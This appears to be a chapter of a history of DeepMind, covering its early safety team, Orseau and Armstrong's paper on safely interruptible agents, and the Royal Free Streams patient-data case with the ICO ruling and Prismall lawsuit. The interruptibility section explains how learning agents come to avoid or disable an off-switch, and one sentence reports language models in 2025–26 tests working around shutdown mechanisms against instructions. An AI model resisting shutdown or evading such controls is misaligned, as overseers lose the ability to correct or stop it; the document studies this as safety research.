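Laurent Orseau was the first DeepMind researcher to become widely known for safety work. He wrote the interruptibility paper with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced it on 1 June and also described Armstrong as a MIRI research associate. Legg had doubts about MIRI's overall strategy, but they evidently did not stop DeepMind from working with people close to MIRI.

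In November 2016 Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's AI safety group. Krakovna, who had reported on Legg's panel a year before, had a Harvard doctorate in statistics. She had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, with the physicist Max Tegmark and DeepMind's early investor Jaan Tallinn. Leike studied how to design or learn a good objective for an agent and how to give agents an incentive to act in people's interests. Ortega had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and applied ideas from information theory and physics to decision-making.

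Business Insider could not establish when the group had formed, and DeepMind did not immediately reply to its questions. Its report gave no headcount, so it did not show how much of the company's effort went into safety. TIME later wrote that Legg had led the technical safety team since founding the company. He may well have directed safety work from the beginning, but the three recruits whose names became public arrived almost three years after the sale.

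Several of these researchers had a background in the mathematics of idealised agents. Legg's doctoral supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that could in principle learn any environment a computer can simulate. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*, Leike won a student prize that year for a paper on learning in general environments, written with Hutter, Orseau and Tor Lattimore. Orseau and Armstrong presented their work on interruption at the same conference, and it also ends with a proof about an idealised agent.

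The most influential safety paper of 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was published in June and came mainly from researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, rather than from DeepMind. It described problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could test on existing systems, such as how a robot can explore without causing damage. DeepMind's group took up some of the same questions. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike listed safe exploration and avoiding side effects among the important problems that very few people were thinking hard about. He said the team was short of qualified people and wanted to hire more.

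### How interruptions can mislead a robot

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the robot earns nothing. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its owners would still prefer it to go out.

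At the NIPS symposium, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, had said he could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine. This robot was given no such instinct, but it still avoids the place where people interrupt it because its rewards are lower there.

Whether a robot develops this habit depends on how it learns. In one simplified example, each trip consists of two actions. The robot goes out, which earns no reward, and then either loads a box for a reward of 1 or returns for a reward of 0. Half the time, a person makes it return. The example leaves out discounting and occasional random exploration.

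Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates the value of going out as if the robot will take its best-rated action next. That action is loading, so going out is worth 0 + 1 = 1, and the robot goes out. People often force it to return, but this doesn't affect the value because Q-learning never uses returning in the calculation.

Sarsa is a similar method that uses the action the robot actually takes next. (The name spells out the sequence of state, action, reward, state, action.) Its target is

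target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is that next action. On half the trips a′ is loading, which gives a target of 1, and on the other half it is the forced return, which gives 0. The estimate settles at 0.5. Sorting pays 0.6, so the robot stays inside.

Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with one change. When a person interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. Without the interruption, the robot would have loaded the box, so the value of going out returns to 1.

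Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is likely to introduce another bias. In earlier work, Armstrong had suggested giving the agent a compensating reward for each interruption. The 2016 paper instead changes how the interruption happens.

### The interruption scheme and the proofs

In the scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with an interruption policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". A function I gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal. A number θ limits how often the interruption takes effect, so the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy the rest of the time.

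The limit exists because an agent has to try things to learn about them. If people stopped the warehouse robot on every trip, it would never load a box and so never learn that loading one gives a reward of 1. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent sometimes carry on after someone presses the button, but they require θ to rise towards 1 so that the button becomes more reliable over time.

An agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions do not, in the long run, change what it learns to do when left alone. To make this exact, take everything that has happened to the agent up to some moment, interruptions included. Compare the reward it can expect from there under its own policy with what the best possible policy would earn, assuming in both cases that nobody interrupts again. In the strong form of the definition,

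V(best policy) − V(agent's policy) → 0

as time goes on. The weak form only requires the average of this gap to shrink to zero, so the agent may still have occasional bad stretches. Either form must hold whatever the interruption policy is and whatever triggers it, for some schedule on which θ rises to 1.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense, and that a repaired version of Sarsa meets the strong definition. The positive results require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often while its rate of random exploration falls to zero. For example, the exploration rate and the button's failure rate can both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a situation. The chance of an uninterrupted random action is then proportional to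 the product of the two rates, 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If both rates shrank in proportion to 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the agent might permanently stop trying some actions.

They also proved that an agent can learn correctly and still avoid interruptions. In their example, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in a safe place, or earn 1 by leaving for a place where it may be interrupted and earn nothing for a step. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, leaving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. But if interruptions take effect at least half the time, leaving is worth at most 1.75, and an agent that allows for them correctly will stay in the safe place forever. A safely interruptible agent leaves because it acts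 on the false assumption that it will never be interrupted again.

The last proof concerns an ideal agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed, which no real computer could run. The agent has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. It follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits its experience, with occasional bursts of random exploration. Orseau and Armstrong chose it over AIXI because AIXI does not explore enough to be sure of reaching the best behaviour. With the original rate of exploration, the button would still have failed about 38% of the time after a million steps. They made the agent explore more often, which cut that figure to about 7%, and proved that the new version is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

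They presented this agent as a counterexample to a worry they traced to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down because shutdown would lower its expected reward. The agent shows that great learning ability and tolerance of interruption can go together. It is little evidence of how often they will, since its designers arranged for it to leave interruptions out of its plans.

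### What the result leaves out

All these guarantees concern the limit of endless learning, and none specifies how long the bias will take to disappear. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite set of situations in which the agent can always get from any one to any other, which rules out irreversible damage. Yet Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions to stop a robot whose behaviour may have irreversible consequences. The proof for the ideal agent allows for irreversible mistakes, but that agent cannot be built.

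The proofs also do not cover DeepMind's famous programs. They apply to an agent that stores a separate value for each action in each situation, whereas DQN used a neural network. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. AlphaGo's self-play training used such a method.

The guarantee also depends on the interruption working by changing which action the robot chooses. Suppose instead that a person outside picks the robot up and carries it in, whatever action it has chosen. In the robot's experience, going out now leads to a box half the time and to nothing the other half. Q-learning would value going out at 0.5, as Sarsa did, so the robot would stay in.

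Even when the scheme works as intended, it gives the agent no incentive to allow interruptions. If the warehouse robot could disable the remote control without losing reward, Q-learning would value loading at 1 with or without the remote. The robot would neither gain nor lose by disabling it, so a very small reward for doing so would make that the better choice. An agent that understands what the button does and plans ahead is a harder case, because it can work out, without ever having been interrupted, that interruptions reduce its reward. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes.

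Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the agent a correct reward function, which is hard. They left open whether θ could rise faster. They also pointed out that an agent that ignores future interruptions will not prepare for them. If its owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, they will want it to put down what it is carrying first, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. The existing scheme is better suited to something like a Mars rover training on Earth, where engineers move it back to its starting point whenever it strays. The rover should not learn to rely on this, because nobody will be there to move it on Mars.

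Newspapers nevertheless reported the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. The phrase came from the paper's abstract, which describes an operator who needs to "press the big red button". In 2017, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues called the description misleading because a kill switch is easy to install, and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. They extended the idea to several agents learning together, where interrupting one agent can bias what another learns. For example, if a person often stops the car in front, the car behind may learn to keep away from it. They showed that agents that learn independently can avoid this bias if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

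In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models disabled or worked around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

The DeepMind group's first well-known joint result was a 2017 paper with OpenAI on learning from human preferences. As Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris, people compared pairs of video clips, and a neural network learned from their choices what to reward. It learned this well enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

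## What went wrong with the Royal Free patient data?

DeepMind's first serious public failure involved a phone app called Streams. DeepMind Health, the unit Suleyman led, built it for the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS). The trust started sending DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, without telling them, more than a year before doctors began to rely on the app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, ruled that the trust had not complied with that law.

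### What Streams did

Streams alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Estimates of the deaths linked to it in Britain range from 40,000 to 100,000 a year, and prompt care could prevent some of them. Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rising level is a warning sign.

The app used a fixed formula, which NHS England had published in 2014, to compare a patient's new creatinine result with earlier ones. If someone's usual level is 80 micromoles per litre and the new result is 130, the ratio is about 1.6. This is above the formula's threshold of 1.5, so Streams would send an alert to a clinician's iPhone with the patient's medical history. Before Streams, clinicians had to collect that information from several hospital systems.

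The formula involves no machine learning, according to evidence in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), the High Court's ruling on a patient's later lawsuit. The ruling gives the most detailed account of the project, but much of that account comes from Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop Streams and still worked for Google.

In October 2015 DeepMind asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury, because the NHS formula missed some cases and raised false alarms. The committee agreed two weeks later. DeepMind says that the study was part of a wider project called Patient Rescue, which it dropped, and that it used the Royal Free's records only for Streams. The patient's lawyers could not contradict this, but pointed out that DeepMind had not explained when or why it dropped the project.

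### The 2015 agreement

Google signed an information sharing agreement with the Royal Free at the end of September 2015. It covered kidney alerts, but also tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems".

The hospitals' computers generated a message whenever staff admitted, moved or discharged a patient, ordered a test or received a result. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, and sometimes notes that staff had typed in. DeepMind also received codes for past diagnoses and procedures, and the results of blood tests that family doctors had sent to the Royal Free's laboratories. Many records were partial, and some might show only a single visit. The agreement covered five years of past records, but Hughes said the trust sent four years at most because much of the older data was unusable. A live feed kept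 adding new records.

Under the Data Protection Act 1998, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal responsibility. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The agreement made the trust the controller and DeepMind the processor.

### How the arrangement became public

DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning the scale of the data. The journalist Hal Hodson revealed the scale in New Scientist on 29 April. Google responded that it would use the records only for kidney injury, whatever the agreement allowed.

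In June the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO and to the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the government on patient confidentiality. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) adds that the medical devices regulator soon found that DeepMind should have registered Streams with it. DeepMind had begun live tests in December 2015 but did not register the app until August 2016.

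A freedom of information request that June also uncovered a legally non-binding memorandum that DeepMind and the trust had signed in January. Both organisations were still publicly describing a kidney app, but the memorandum described a five-year partnership that might predict which patients would deteriorate or die, and help to manage beds.

Royal Free and DeepMind replaced their first agreement on 10 November 2016. In a letter to Caldicott, *Request for Information* (2016), Royal Free said the new five-year contract was clearer about what DeepMind would do. But medConfidential (2017) objected that DeepMind was still receiving a regular file on every patient, including those whose care did not involve Streams.

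### Why "direct care" was the wrong justification

Hospital staff routinely share confidential information without asking the patient, as when a surgeon passes a patient's notes to a nurse at handover. The patient has implicitly consented, because the sharing is for their own care and most people would expect it. The Royal Free relied on this principle, known as implied consent for direct care. Streams would help clinicians treat kidney injury, and the trust reasoned that because any patient might develop it, DeepMind could hold every patient's records in case they were needed.

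Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, objected that most of these people were not receiving care for their kidneys. The trust itself said that kidney injury affected more than one in six inpatients, which leaves up to five sixths without it. Powles and Hodson acknowledged that the line is less clear in practice, because checking a patient for kidney injury is also a form of care. But the data included people who had never had the blood test, people who had left the hospital for good and people who had died. The trust's reasoning would also have allowed DeepMind to hold the records of every NHS patient, since anyone in Britain might one day arrive at the Royal Free with failing kidneys.

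Caldicott raised the simpler problem that the data could not have been there for anyone's direct care during the first sixteen months, because clinicians did not start using Streams for treatment until February 2017. She raised this with the ICO in October 2016, in the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), and suggested that the trust consider taking the data back. In her December letter to the trust, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she wrote that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it, and that the sharing did not match what patients would reasonably expect. In February 2017 she concluded that the transfer had an "inappropriate legal basis". Her office had no formal powers then, so the decision fell to the ICO.

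Caldicott's argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on where monitoring ends and treatment begins, and it would hold even if every patient in the data had kidney injury.

### Powles and Hodson's wider critique

Powles, a legal scholar, and Hodson, who had broken the story, published their paper in March 2017. They argued that the public had only DeepMind's word for how it would use the records. DeepMind had promised, for example, that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", but Powles and Hodson found almost nothing in the contract to enforce this.

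They also argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, which would have meant it shared legal responsibility with the trust. DeepMind was storing, structuring and formatting the data with expertise the trust lacked, and the agreement did not clearly require it to act only on the trust's instructions.

Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind could have built the app with much less data if the hospital had sent a patient's history only after the patient had the blood test that starts the check. They wrote that the hospital's systems ought to be able to do this if they could not already. They also compared the Royal Free with a records project around Bristol that had mailed information to everyone in the area and let them opt out. DeepMind was more careful in its next projects. For research with Moorfields Eye Hospital, it announced the purpose and the amount of data, one million eye scans,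 and Moorfields removed patients' identities before sharing the scans.

DeepMind and the Royal Free replied in a joint statement that the paper misrepresented how the NHS uses technology and contained serious errors. Powles and Hodson had written that DeepMind lacked the approvals it needed for research. The court record counts against them on this point, because the ethics committee had approved DeepMind's machine learning study in November 2015. That approval is a weak defence of the transfer, though, because DeepMind had told the committee that it would anonymise the data or replace names with codes.

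Hughes later gave a more specific defence, saying that DeepMind designed Streams using invented patients and that clinicians then tested it on real ones by comparing its alerts with their own diagnoses. He estimated that the tests involved the records of only 200 to 300 people. The other records were in the system, but nobody opened them through the app during the tests. He also said the tests were not meant to refine the app's design, whereas the trust had told Caldicott in 2016 that they were. The High Court did not decide which account was right.

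If Hughes is right, the intrusion was smaller than the headline figure suggests. But his estimate makes it harder to explain why DeepMind needed 1.6 million records so early. The formula uses only data from the previous 12 months, so older records could help only clinicians reading a patient's history, and clinicians could not yet use Streams for that. In 2016 or 2017 the trust had DeepMind delete everything from before about November 2014.

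### The ICO's decision

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, announced her decision on 3 July 2017. She found that the trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles, which Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) and Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017) set out:

- Principle 1, fair and lawful processing: the trust had no valid legal basis for the tests and had not told patients enough.
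- Principle 3, no excessive data: it had not shown that the tests needed 1.6 million records.
- Principle 6, patients' rights: people who did not know about the transfer could not object to it.
- Principle 7, proper safeguards: the 2015 agreement did not do enough to hold DeepMind to the minimum of data and to limited purposes.

The trust assessed the effect on privacy only after DeepMind had the data, according to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. Denham asked the trust to sign an undertaking. Its terms, set out in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, complete a new privacy assessment and commission an outside audit. The trust could keep using Streams in the meantime.

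Denham could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that later represented patients against Google, thought the breaches were serious enough for a fine close to the maximum. But a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman doubted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that this one met the test. Nobody had shown that the data had leaked or that any patient had been harmed.

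The decision was against the trust alone, because the Act placed these duties on controllers. Denham concluded that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind only its processor, rejecting Powles and Hodson's view. A&O Shearman went further and called DeepMind's involvement a "red herring", because most of the same failings would have occurred if the hospital had tested its own app. That is true of the missing legal basis and the failure to inform patients, but not of the loosely worded contract, which Google had also signed.

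DeepMind accepted some of the blame in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, where Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that "we underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". They said the company had thought about what doctors and nurses wanted but not about its accountability to patients. They admitted DeepMind should have publicised the work in 2015 and written a more detailed agreement.

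### The review panel, the audit and the move to Google

Suleyman and King also pointed to a panel of nine independent reviewers, which they said DeepMind had invited "long before any regulatory or media criticism". DeepMind announced the panel about two months before Hodson's article, but it didn't meet until June 2016, after the article. Its members were public, unlike those of the ethics board. But DeepMind had chosen them, and Powles and Hodson doubted that they would ever denounce a project like the Royal Free's. In July 2016 the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, told medConfidential that from what the reviewers had seen, they believed DeepMind was willing to remain within the law. A year later the ICO found that the arrangement they were reviewing had broken the law.

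The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit that the ICO had required, and concluded in May 2018 that the Royal Free had not breached its duty of confidence. Its test was whether sharing the data would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, replied in a letter that the law had moved towards what a patient would reasonably expect, and that Linklaters had relied heavily on a case about anonymised data decided before the Human Rights Act came into force (National Data Guardian, 2018). A clinician with good intentions could pass Linklaters' test without telling patients about the transfer, whereas their not knowing matters a great deal under hers. The ICO closed the case in July 2019, satisfied that the trust had done what it asked.

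In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's health division, and the review panel ended. Google completed the move in September 2019. Many people had understood DeepMind's assurances to mean that Google would stay at a distance, but now Google was running the app. The hospitals remained the data controllers, and the move did not show that anyone had linked patients' records to Google accounts.

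The medical results were modest. Alistair Connell and colleagues published an evaluation in 2019 that compared emergency patients with kidney injury before and after the Royal Free introduced Streams, and with patients at another hospital that did not use it. Staff recognised kidney injury faster. Kidney recovery and survival did not change immediately. Recovery at the Royal Free improved gradually, but the trend was not significantly different from that at the other hospital. A companion study found that costs fell by about £2,000 per patient, excluding the cost of the technology. The hospital introduced a specialist response team along with the app, so neither study can isolate the effect of Streams.

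The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury around November 2019 and had stopped using it entirely by the end of January 2023.

### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, after the Supreme Court rejected a similar case against Google in 2021. In 2022 he brought a second claim, for misuse of private information, seeking damages for patients' loss of control over their records.

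To sue on behalf of the whole group, Prismall had to show that every member had a viable claim. The High Court therefore considered the weakest case, a hypothetical patient who had visited hospital once for nothing sensitive, had already made the visit public and had suffered no distress. In this scenario, the patient's record did not name the condition, and DeepMind stored it securely for up to a year without anyone looking at it. The judge found that such a patient had no realistic prospect of winning more than trivial damages, and struck out the whole claim in May 2023.

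The Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) says the judges accepted that people can normally expect their medical notes to stay private, but not in every case. *The Data Brief*, published by the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, said the ruling had probably ended this kind of group claim in information law. The law reporter ICLR's case history, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, lists no later judgment.

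Neither court decided whether DeepMind had misused the records of patients with more sensitive medical histories, such as a serious illness. Those patients would have had to sue individually.
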